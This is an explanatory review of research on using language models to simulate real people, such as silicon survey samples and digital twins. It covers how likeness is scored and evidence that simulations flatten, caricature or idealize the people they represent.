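# Do Language Models Idealize the Real People They Simulate?

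## Simulating a real person with a language model, and how likeness is scored

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. If a researcher gives it a description of a person and asks how that person would answer a survey question, the model produces an answer. A *simulation of a person* is the answers, choices or text a language model produces when instructed to respond as one particular real person would. A *digital twin* is a simulation built from a large record of one person's own answers or behaviour. A *silicon sample* is a set of simulated survey respondents, usually built from short demographic profiles, that stands in for a population rather than for any individual in it.

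Simulating people is attractive mostly because it is faster and cheaper than studying them directly. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), simulating 1,052 American adults from interviews cost about 0.3 cents per answer. The same people's answers in a second survey wave cost about 12 cents each, though the simulation first needed an interview, and the session that contained it cost $60 a person. Social scientists hope to pilot experiments on simulated people before they recruit real ones, and *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists ten companies that already offer customer research of this kind. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that another company, Simile, which Park founded with two co-authors, raised $100 million in February 2026. *Post-training makes large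 language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) mentions other proposed uses, including simulated patients on whom psychiatrists could practise and forecasts of how the public would respond to a policy. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions twins that negotiate, work or date on their owner's behalf.

These uses need different kinds of likeness. A company estimating average demand for a product can use twins that mix up individual customers, but someone whose twin negotiates a salary needs it to match them specifically. Random errors mostly cancel out in a large sample. Errors that are mostly in one direction don't, and a larger simulated sample only makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

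### Ways to build a simulation

The most common method puts a description of the person, the *persona*, into the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. An *empty persona* contains nothing about the person, so it produces the model's default answers. A demographic persona gives only traits such as age, sex and party. Peng and colleagues used much more detail. For each simulated person, or twin, they supplied about 128,000 characters containing the person's own answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and money. The answers came from a survey by Toubia and colleagues of 2,058 Americans, conducted in four waves. Each participant's questionnaire and raw responses were merged into one record, which lists every question the person saw, the available options and the option chosen. The questions planned for testing the twin were then removed,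 because otherwise a high score might show only that the model can look up an answer.

The form of the record also affects accuracy. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household panel in two ways, from a narrative summary of each person and from the raw questions and answers laid out as a conversation. When the prompt included all the available information, the raw record gave higher accuracy in all three models tested, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. The gains ranged from under half a percentage point to nearly ten points.

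A second method stores material about the person outside the prompt and retrieves what is relevant to the question. In the first version of their study, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o read each interview four times, as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and write up to 20 observations each time. For each new question, the model first chose the most suitable expert. The system then added that expert's notes to the transcript and had the model consider why the participant might pick each option before predicting one. The researchers have since rebuilt the simulations around a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and simply include the self-reports in its prompt.

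Fine-tuning, the third method, trains the model further on human answers, shifting its weights towards producing such answers. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, and tested it on the other participants. A model trained this way has learned how people in general answer those questions, which a prompted model has not, so comparing the two is not quite fair. It is also ambiguous whether the training aims at fidelity to a target person or at generic human-likeness, which Brunet (2026) separates in *Identity from the Outside*. The two are independent, so a chatbot can pass for human without resembling anyone in particular.

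### Three shapes of error

No simulation matches its person on every answer. Whether models idealize the people they simulate depends on the pattern of mismatches across many people.

*Flattening* means that simulated people differ from one another less than the real people do. The sceptic comes out a little less sceptical and the enthusiast a little less enthusiastic. *Idealization* means that the errors lean consistently toward what people think good, or toward what is rational and well informed. *Caricature* means that the simulation exaggerates the features that set a person or group apart, so that a mild sceptic becomes a fierce one. (Caricature in free text takes a more formal definition. On a rating scale it is enough to look for answers pushed outward.)

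A simulation can make individuals too similar while also making liberals and conservatives too different. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic traits, the simulated answers to a standard American social survey had 70 per cent of the spread of the human answers, which is flattening. But the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.57 in the simulations, compared with 0.26 among the participants.

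A simulation can make people seem better than they are in two ways. One is *moral idealization*, which makes them kinder, more honest or more polite. Wu and Shi (2026) give a clear example in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. Their simulated respondents read about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and who either keeps quiet or reports it. They then rated the physician's motives on a six-point scale. When the physician reported the fraud, all four of the recent Claude models tested rated concern for others higher than human respondents did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points, and a wish to harm the colleague lower, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. But when the physician stayed silent, a fifth model, Gemma 4 12B, rated every motive lower than people did, including the good ones. In a parallel story with free-text answers,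 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of human respondents named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, depending on how the story ended, compared with at most 1 per cent of Gemma's completions.

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) similarly reports more agreement, praise and optimism in simulated conversations than in human ones, and concludes that models simulate "how people wish to behave rather than how they actually do".

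In *rational idealization*, which researchers usually call *hyper-rationality*, a model simulates people as better informed than they are, or as choosing more like textbook rational agents. Peng and colleagues found both. On questions with objectively correct answers, for instance, the simulated twins tended to show perfect knowledge where their human counterparts did not.

Economic games can distinguish moral idealization from rational idealization. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money, say 100 tokens, with a second player who has no say. Because the recipient cannot reward or punish the division, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the game as a pure measure of prosociality. A player maximizes earnings by keeping everything. Real players typically give away 20 to 30 per cent, according to *Large language models converge on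 competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). A morally idealized simulation would therefore give too much, and a rationally idealized one too little. A model with both tendencies could match the human average by accident.

In Park and colleagues' data, the same simulations behaved more virtuously than the real people in one game and more selfishly in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players earns more by betraying the other, 98 per cent of the demographic simulations cooperated, compared with 64 per cent of participants. In the public-goods game, each dollar a player puts into the common pot returns only fifty cents to that player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. The simulations contributed 56 per cent of their money, while participants contributed 74 per cent.

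In the trust game, one player sends money, the experimenters triple it, and a second player decides how much to send back. Participants in the second role returned 47 per cent of the tripled amount on average, so each dollar sent brought back $1.41, and sending everything was both the most trusting choice and the most profitable. Participants sent 68 per cent, while the demographic simulations sent 54 per cent, which was further from both the trusting ideal and the profitable one. This looks more like a tendency to split the money in half, so an error that leans in one direction isn't always a sign of idealization.

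### The scores

For one question put to *n* people, *hᵢ* is person *i*'s answer, *sᵢ* is the answer given by the simulation of that person, and *R* is the width of the answer scale, which is 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages of the two sets of answers are *h̄* and *s̄*, and SD is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

*Individual-level accuracy* is one minus the average distance between a person's answer and the simulation's answer, as a share of the scale:

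accuracy = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |*sᵢ* − *hᵢ*| / *R*

If a person answers 5 on the 1 to 7 scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy for that pair is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Some studies define accuracy more strictly. On their social survey, Park and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the person's choice exactly, so an answer one option away scores zero. Accuracy percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

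*Correlation across people* measures how well the simulations rank people in the order of their real answers to one question:

*r* = Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*hᵢ* − *h̄*) / √[Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² × Σ (*hᵢ* − *h̄*)²]

A large gain in correlation can come with little gain in accuracy. On one question in Peng and colleagues' study, about feeling a lack of control, replacing demographic personas with full ones raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The full personas made it much easier to predict who felt less in control than whom, but only slightly easier to predict each person's answer.

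Other studies compute a correlation across questions for one person, which measures something different. In an invented example, a woman answers 6, 2 and 4 to three questions whose averages over all respondents are 5.5, 2.5 and 4. If those averages are used as her simulated answers, the correlation is exactly 1, but the same averages could also be used to simulate her neighbour. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that a high correlation of this kind can come entirely from the *item means*, the average human answers to each question, without any information about the person.

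Three more scores compare the simulated group with the real one:

spread ratio = SD(*s*) / SD(*h*)

average signed error = *s̄* − *h̄*

Glass's Δ = (*s̄* − *h̄*) / SD(*h*)

A spread ratio below 1 means flattening: the simulated answers vary less than the human ones. The signed error shows whether the simulated answers are too high or too low, which accuracy doesn't show because it uses absolute values. Glass's Δ divides the signed error by the human standard deviation, so researchers can average it over questions with different scales.

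None of these three requires matching simulations to people. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling the simulated answers among participants would leave the averages and the spread unchanged, even though every prediction might then belong to the wrong person. They therefore distinguish three levels of fidelity: to the item mean, to the distribution of answers, and to the individual. Of the 52 empirical papers they reviewed that apply simulated answers, 35 tested only the first level and 11 tested up to the second. Six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, but none of those six reported how well the item mean alone would have predicted those answers.

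Finally, people do not agree perfectly with themselves. *Retest agreement* is the accuracy formula with the person's own answer some weeks later in place of the simulation's. Toubia and colleagues found an average of 81.72 per cent over 17 tasks. Researchers use this figure as the practical ceiling for a simulation, and often divide accuracy by it, which yields headline numbers such as "85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves". The ceiling is not a strict one, since the second answer carries chance variation of its own. (How much of a person's answer is stable and how much is noise is a separate measurement.)

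### Five invented people

This made-up example shows how the scores behave. Five people rate their trust in strangers from 1 to 7 and answer 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Three models simulate them, each with one of the three shapes of error, and a fourth "simulation" guesses 4 for everyone.

| Simulated answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people | Spread ratio | Signed error | Glass's Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
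| Flattened: 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Idealized: 3, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.75 | +1.6 | +0.72 |
| Caricatured: 1, 1, 4, 7, 7 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 4 | 0.73 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The caricature has the best accuracy, and the flattened set has the highest correlation even though it has lost two thirds of the human spread. The idealized set misses by 1.6 points on average, the same as guessing 4 for everyone, so accuracy alone cannot show that every simulated person is too trusting. Correlation cannot show it either, because it ignores any constant added to the answers, and the idealized set's 0.94 is practically the same as the flattened set's 0.95. Only the signed error and Glass's Δ distinguish the idealized set from the others.

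The idealized set also has a spread ratio below 1, although its members were not moved toward the middle. The most trusting person already scored 7, the top of the scale, and could not go higher. Idealization therefore produces some flattening as a side effect when scores are near the end of a scale.

Dividing the accuracy score by retest agreement does not help. If the five people answered 2, 3, 5, 5 and 6 a few weeks later, their retest agreement would be 0.90, and guessing 4 for everyone would still be "81 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves".

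The signed error also has limits. Someone has to decide which end of the scale counts as good, and the sign must flip for a question such as how often a person lies. A model that always answers near the middle will also show a flattering error wherever real people score near the bad end, even if it isn't idealizing them. Stronger evidence of idealization comes from questions where real people already score on the good side of the middle and the simulations score better still. The main summaries in Peng and colleagues and in Park and colleagues use the absolute value of Glass's Δ, which measures how far the simulated averages are off but not in which direction, so the direction has to be checked in the individual questions.

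### Base models and post-trained models

A *base model* is trained only to predict text. Developers train it further to be a helpful and acceptable assistant, and the result is a *post-trained model*, the kind people use in a chatbot. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists the usual stages of this further training. The model learns from example responses in supervised fine-tuning and instruction tuning. It learns to produce the responses people prefer through direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

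Post-training probably affects how a model simulates people. A base model learns to predict text that includes people being petty, confused and rude, and post-training replaces that goal with a different one. If raters reward agreeable, even-tempered answers, the model may make the people it simulates agreeable and even-tempered too, which would be moral idealization. If developers reward correct solutions to reasoning problems, the model may stop reproducing common human mistakes, which would be rational idealization. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, call the general effect a "normative bias".

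To test whether post-training reduces likeness, Binz and colleagues assembled transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the responses people actually made. The base model beat its post-trained counterpart in almost every direct comparison across three families of open models. The differences were small on average, 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but larger in newer generations. The post-trained models' single most likely answers also matched people's less often, so the differences cannot be due only to post-trained models giving less varied answers and missing the noise in human behaviour.

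It is less clear how post-training would produce a kinder picture of people. Wu and Shi used linear probes, which are simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity, to test whether Gemma forms a cynical view of the whistleblower but has learned not to express it. The internal signal for the two selfish or hostile motives was as weak as the model's ratings of them. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were well above the internal signal. This suggests that the ratings overstated virtue and did not conceal a more cynical view.

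Further training does not always make a model less human. Binz and colleagues also evaluated Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychological experiments. It predicted human responses better than the same model before fine-tuning, even on tasks absent from its training. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that, for written replies on Reddit and StackExchange, training on what people wrote removed much of the gap between model and human responses, while training on what people prefer could widen it.

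## Survey respondents simulated from short profiles

Silicon sampling began with *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3, a 2020 base model from OpenAI, to simulate participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of American voters. For each real participant, the researchers wrote a short first-person backstory stating up to ten facts, such as race, age, gender, ideology, party and churchgoing. The backstory ended in an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for, and the researchers recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name.

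People who write on the internet are not a fair sample of the electorate, so the researchers took the mix of people from the survey and only the votes from the model:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

GPT-3 supplies the first factor and the survey supplies the second. For the total to be accurate, the model has to be right on average about each kind of person, but it can be wrong about many individuals. Argyle and colleagues therefore made their claim about groups, and wrote that their thesis "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

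The averages came out close. Mitt Romney's simulated share of the two-party vote in 2012 was 39.1 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent among the participants, and Donald Trump's in 2016 was 43.2 per cent, compared with 47.7. For 2020, which came after the end of GPT-3's training data, the simulated figure for Trump was 47.2 per cent and the real one 41.2. The errors ran against the Republican twice and against the Democrat once, so there was no steady partisan lean. Simulated and reported votes matched for 97 per cent of strong partisans, whose backstories more or less gave the answer away, but for only 53 to 62 per cent of pure independents. (Other researchers have since rescored these predictions person by person.)

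GPT-3 did not make its simulated people nicer, either. In another part of the study, real and simulated participants each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges called 41.0 per cent of the GPT-3 lists and 39.8 per cent of the human lists extreme. One simulated Democrat described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, tried the idea on ChatGPT, a post-trained model, with worse results. They simulated each of 7,530 ANES participants 30 times from demographic and political traits, and had the simulations rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The overall averages were again fairly close, but the simulated answers varied too little. Partisans feel warmer towards their own party than towards the other one, and the standard deviation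 of this gap was 16.1 points in the simulated answers and 31.4 in the human ones, a spread ratio of about 0.51. The gap was also too wide, at 12.5 points above its 2012 level in the simulations and 7.8 points above it among real partisans. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were therefore too similar to others in their own party (flattening) and too hostile to the other party (caricature).

These errors matter to anyone who pilots a study on simulated people. Judging by the simulated data, a researcher would need only 33 partisans to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting the change since 2012, but the human data show that the study would need nearly ten times as many. Bisbee and colleagues also estimated how each trait related to each rating. The simulated and human data gave significantly different results for 48 per cent of these estimates, and in about a third of those cases the sign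 was reversed.

The same prompt also produced different ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model, and the coldest ratings had become warmer. Bisbee and colleagues suspected that further training on human feedback had caused the change, but they could not check because OpenAI controls the model. If they were right, the update made the simulated respondents more polite even though the real public had not changed.

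Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are several generations old. But Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models and still found severe problems with sensitivity to wording. In *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues, including several of the inventors of silicon sampling, urge social scientists to keep to the goal of scientific inference, with the validation of model output as their main example.

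### Biographies written by the model

A silicon sample of this kind needs profiles from a survey of real people. Many companies have a language model invent the profiles instead. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the results by varying how much of each profile the model wrote.

In the first condition, the model wrote no part of the persona, which contained only age, sex, race and state, in combinations that matched census data. In the second, the model added measurable facts such as income, education and occupation, which it chose from fixed lists. In the third, it filled in open-ended entries, including political affiliation and leisure preferences. In the last, it turned the census facts into a free-form biography.

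Li and colleagues created 1,000 personas of each type for every American state and simulated the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the census-only personas came closest to the real results. The simulated electorate moved left as the model wrote more of each persona, until every state voted Democratic in the 2024 simulation. The drift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the training data presumably contained those results, and it persisted when one model wrote the personas and another voted. Outside politics, personas with more model-written detail more often chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so it is unclear whether this drift made the simulation less accurate.

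Part of the political drift may come from how the model invents personas. If it makes too many of them Democrats, the simulated votes will lean Democratic, however faithfully it simulates each persona. This would fit with the almost complete absence of partisan lean in the simulations that Park and colleagues built from what real participants said about themselves. At least one model, the Chinese Yi-34B, leaned substantially to the right. Still, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that has run its own experiments, reports that AI estimates are generally less accurate for Republican views than for Democratic ones.

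Li and colleagues also measured how positive the personas' wording was, using TextBlob, a simple program that rates text from negative to positive. The more the model wrote, the more positive the score, and the free biographies scored highest. In a word cloud of the biographies for Florida, "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were prominent, and words for hardship were missing.

This is weaker evidence of moral idealization than it looks. A table of income brackets and job categories contains hardly any emotional words, so almost any biography would score as more positive. Real people may also leave out the worst parts when they describe themselves to strangers. Comparing the generated biographies with ones written by real Floridians of the same age, sex and race would settle the matter. Li and colleagues offer the cheerful, emotional tone as an explanation for the skewed opinions,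 but an invented party label could shift the votes even without that tone.

### Votes of named legislators

Unlike invented voters, simulated legislators can be checked one by one against real people, because legislators vote in public under their own names. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 710 members of that parliament on 47 votes from 2024, or 27,770 individual decisions. The most successful persona gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group. The prompt explained each proposal with debate speeches by representatives of the groups, in random order and without the names of politicians or parties. The model then voted for, voted against or abstained. The researchers used older models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, and chose Llama because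 its stated training cut-off came before the first vote.

They scored the predictions with a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three options according to how common each option was. For each option, F1 combines the share of predicted votes that were correct with the share of actual votes that the model correctly predicted. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.793. Predicting "for" every time, without using party, would score 0.666, because 77 per cent of the real votes were in favour. Party was the most important detail in the persona. With the smaller Llama model, the name alone scored 0.681, the name and national party 0.722, and the full list 0.728.

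The models predicted too many votes in favour. Llama also predicted almost no abstentions, although these made up 6 per cent of the real votes. Predictions were most accurate for the centre-left and progressive groups and least accurate for the groups at either end of the political spectrum. Llama 3.1 70B supported 43 of the 47 proposals when it was given no persona, so some of the simulated politicians' support appears to come from the model's own tendency to agree.

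This excess of votes in favour could be a kind of idealization, but about two thirds of the speeches in the prompts also supported the proposals. Kreutner and colleagues therefore had Llama rewrite the speeches to argue the opposite side. The simulated politicians then voted against the proposals slightly too often, so much of their apparent agreeableness came from the speeches in the prompt. Simulated members of the far-left and far-right groups, whose views were furthest from the model's default, switched their votes often, while those in the centrist groups mostly voted as before.

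Votes within a national party also varied slightly less in the simulation, with a median variance of 0.11 compared with 0.13 in reality. The missing abstentions may have a more ordinary cause. Real members may abstain when their national party and European group want different things, but simulated members have no career at stake with either.

### Silicon samples in 2026

More recent work distinguishes between how much a model gains from knowing a person's group and how much it gets right about the individual. Small models did poorly on both. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) added eight demographic traits of real Americans to prompts containing World Values Survey questions. Exact matches with the person's answer fell from 37.0 to 36.6 per cent for Llama-2-13B and rose from 39.1 to 39.8 per cent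 for Qwen3-4B. Random guessing would have scored 27.3 per cent.

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) ran a similar test on the European Social Survey, using 30 countries, 42 questions and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the persona gave only gender and age, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country raised the correlation to 0.52, but further detail did not consistently improve it. Within countries, the median correlation between individuals' simulated and real answers was at most 0.028, while a simple regression on five demographic traits reached 0.21. Estimating a country's average from the real results of neighbouring countries produced less than a third of the model's error.

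Wang also found that when the prompt gave the answer scale only as numbers, the model ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, including two about the rights of gay people. In ten of the 11, the numbers ran in the opposite direction to the question. Naming the two ends of the scale in words removed most of the problem. A simulated population can therefore look more or less tolerant than the real one because the model reversed the scale, so the direction of its errors may not be evidence of idealization.

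Larger models do use the persona, but they rely on it too much. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) matched 14,000 respondents from the same European survey one to one with simulations by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The personas included people's personal values as well as their demographic traits. The simulated answers correlated 0.28 and 0.26 with the person's own answers. They also estimated the average answer of real people with each profile. The simulated answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with that average, compared with 0.44 for real people's own answers, so the simulations were closer to the typical person with a given profile than real people with that profile were.

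The persona explained 19 per cent of the variance in the human answers. It produced variation equal to 62 per cent of the human variance in Gemini's answers and 47 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. The models exaggerated the differences between people with different personas and left out most of the differences among people with the same persona. Repeated runs with the same persona added only 12 per cent of the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained.

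The ordinary spread ratio can miss this. The persona explained about 70 per cent of the total variation in Gemini's answers, which implies that the total was nearly nine tenths of the human variance and the spread ratio was roughly 0.94. Judged by that ratio alone, Gemini appears to hardly flatten people at all, but only because caricature between groups offsets the flattening within them.

A simulated sample can match the real distribution of answers to every question and still not resemble the real respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of 100 answers. They measured the distance within which 95 per cent of real respondents have a simulated neighbour, then divided it by the equivalent distance for real neighbours. A second human sample would score about 1, and a higher score means a worse match. Six models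 scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. Drawing each answer separately from the real distribution for that question scored 1.16 and 1.25. This method has the advantage of using the human answers, but it ignores whether a person's answers fit together. Some models bunched their respondents around typical profiles, while others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, narrowed the gap in some settings but did not close it.

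Testing a simulation only on familiar questions can make it look more accurate than it is. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system came within about two points of real polls on approval of Trump and on voting for Congress, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their firm, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result.

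*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) is by the founder of a company that sells simulations, who therefore has the opposite interest. Imam fine-tuned an open model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries, such as how one age group answered one question. The model receives a country's overall answers and predicts how a particular group's answers differ from them. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 received the same input for comparison.

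The specialised model got the direction right for 84.3 per cent of the 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise, compared with 82.9 per cent for Opus 5 and 80.9 per cent for Opus 5.5. The gaps between the three are within the margin of error. A statistical model that added each group's usual departure from the national answer scored 76.8 per cent. For 14 to 20 per cent of the differences, the Claude models gave exactly the national figure, which Imam counted as half right. Some of these matches are due to rounding, since the models answered in whole percentages, but they make groups too alike, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini had made them too distinct. Having the national answer in the prompt may explain the contrast.

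The general models did better than the specialised model on questions it had not been trained on. To match the published results, 3.3 per cent of Opus 5.5's answers would have to move to another option, as would 3.7 per cent of Opus 5's and 4.7 per cent of the specialised model's. These errors are small, but they concern groups whose national average was already known, and Imam did not score individuals.

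Imam's simulation of a planned metro closure shows how much the known average helps. Given a standard planning estimate to adjust, the specialised model predicted that 11.8 per cent of affected riders would change their behaviour, close to the estimate's 9.3 per cent. Without the estimate, it predicted 45 per cent, almost regardless of the length of the delay.

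## Digital twins built from 500 answers: the Columbia mega-study

People who share a short profile still differ in most of their opinions, so an obvious remedy for the errors of silicon samples is to tell the model far more about each person. Twin-2K-500, a survey by Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University, provides public data to test this. Its 2,058 participants spent an average of 145 minutes on the four waves in early 2025 and earned $37 each. They answered 14 demographic questions, 279 about personality, 85 testing cognitive ability, 34 about economic preferences such as patience and risk, 48 from classic experiments on biased reasoning, and 40 about whether they would buy a product at a given price.

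Besides each person's opinions, the record includes their wrong answers to questions on numeracy, logic and financial literacy. It also includes their answers to a 13-question social desirability scale, which measures how much someone gives answers that make them look good. A model that used all this would have some idea of how well informed and how self-flattering the person was.

In the first test, on reasoning experiments left out of the answers used to build them, the twins' accuracy was 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects, and nobody had checked whether a simpler persona would do as well. Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same people back between April and June 2025 for 19 new studies, on topics including fake news, privacy, luxury goods, hiring and political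 donations. The researchers compared the 1,784 people who took part in at least one study with their twins on 164 outcomes. Each twin answered the same questions as its human and, in experiments, received the same randomly assigned version. The results appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

The twins ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The prompt instructed the model to stay consistent with the person's earlier answers and to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". Any excess knowledge or rationality in the twins therefore arose despite that instruction.

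The researchers preregistered the 19 studies, the 164 outcomes, the basic scores and 31 broader comparisons, such as whether twins know as much about hidden fees as people do. They did not predict how well the twins would perform overall. The study is best known for five distortions, but the researchers identified these through exploratory analysis of the results, so they are less well supported than the scores.

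### How close the twins came

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers (full persona) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None (empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, random guessing without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the twins' accuracy does not come from information about the individual. The twins beat random guessing by 0.119 of the scale, and the empty persona beat it by 0.105. Adding 500 answers therefore brought the simulated answer closer to the real one by only 0.014, less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference between the full and the demographic persona was too small to distinguish from chance.

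The full persona improved the correlations more. (The empty persona's correlation is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answer changed with the version.) Still, a correlation of 0.197 is low. The twins' average answers were also off by 0.352 human standard deviations, about the error you would expect from asking only ten people. Other researchers have since reanalysed the data to see what the twins predict once the average answer to each question is removed.

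Part of the shortfall comes from the records rather than the model. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on some participants' real answers to a question together with their 500 background answers, then used it to predict everyone else's answers to that question. Even with 650 people in the training data, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins were given no one's answers to the new question, but they matched the correlation XGBoost reached with about 180 people and the accuracy it reached with about 75. Either the 500 answers contain little information about how someone will respond to an unfamiliar question, or such responses are hard to predict from any data.

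GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original survey did no better than ordinary GPT-4.1, to within statistical error. Setting GPT-4.1's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, raised the correlation to 0.232. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record did about as well as the record itself.

### Defaults and stereotypes

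Peng and colleagues call the five distortions insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological bias and hyper-rationality. Insufficient individuation is close to flattening. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and significantly less on 140.

The researchers also measured the distance between sets of answers as a share of the scale. They reasoned that if the model made good use of the 500 answers, a twin should be closer to its human than to an empty persona. Instead, the twins were on average 0.175 from the empty persona and 0.252 from the human.

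This test is harsher than it looks. In the original survey, people's second answers differed from their first by an average of 0.18 of the scale. Those were different questions, but the figure suggests that people answering twice might differ from themselves at least as much as the twins differed from the empty persona. A good forecaster with little information should also stay near the average. If predictions correlate only 0.2 with the real answers, squared error is smallest when they are spread one fifth as widely as the real answers. Some flattening is therefore reasonable in a prediction about one person, but it becomes an error when someone treats the twins as a population, for instance to estimate how many people hold an extreme view.

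For stereotyping, the researchers compared the twins with simulations of the same people from demographic traits alone. These were closer still, at a distance of 0.132, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that the model relies heavily on demographics. But the full persona opens with the same 14 demographic answers, word for word, so the two sets of simulations were bound to resemble each other to some extent. (A later study repeated both distance tests on a newer model.)

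The study of hidden fees provides more direct evidence of stereotyping. In it, 400 people and their twins rated their support for government regulation of such fees on a seven-point scale. For each step from "very liberal" towards "very conservative", support fell by 0.44 points among the people and by about 0.97 among the twins. The twins thus caricatured the participants by making the link between politics and opinion more than twice as strong. On another question, almost every twin answered that its father's education had ended with high school, while the participants' fathers had a wide range of education. The model apparently gave the most typical answer for everyone.

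Twins fit some groups better than others, which is called representation bias. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographic traits, then varied one trait at a time. Predicted accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Flattening alone could explain the result for moderates, since a simulation that gives few extreme answers will fit people who also give few. The result for educated people would make sense if the twins' answers reflect too much knowledge, but the researchers suggest that educated people may be better represented in the training data.

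### More trusting, but not always kinder

Evidence on the direction of the bias comes mainly from the preregistered comparisons. Peng and colleagues call the twins' views "pro-human" and "pro-technology", and Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* summarizes this ideological bias as greater optimism about human behaviour and technology. The averages below come from three of the 19 studies.

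| Question | Scale | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted | 1–3 | 1.73 | 2.22 |
| Most people would take advantage of you | 1–3 | 1.96 | 1.71 |
| Willing to pay higher taxes for everyone's health care | 1–5 | 3.27 | 3.61 |
| Government should raise the living standards of the poor | 1–5 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Important that an employer invests in sustainability | 1–5 | 2.88 | 3.45 |
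| Feeling grateful, after describing a morning routine | 1–7 | 5.19 | 4.34 |
| Concern for people hurt by tariffs, after the same task | 1–7 | 5.45 | 5.04 |

The first three rows are good evidence of moral idealization. On trust, people answered on the wary side of the scale and the twins on the trusting side. On the next two questions, people leaned slightly towards the generous answer and the twins leaned further. A habit of answering near the middle cannot produce these errors. The twins' answers also varied more than the human answers on trust, being taken advantage of and both economic questions, which are exceptions to the general flattening.

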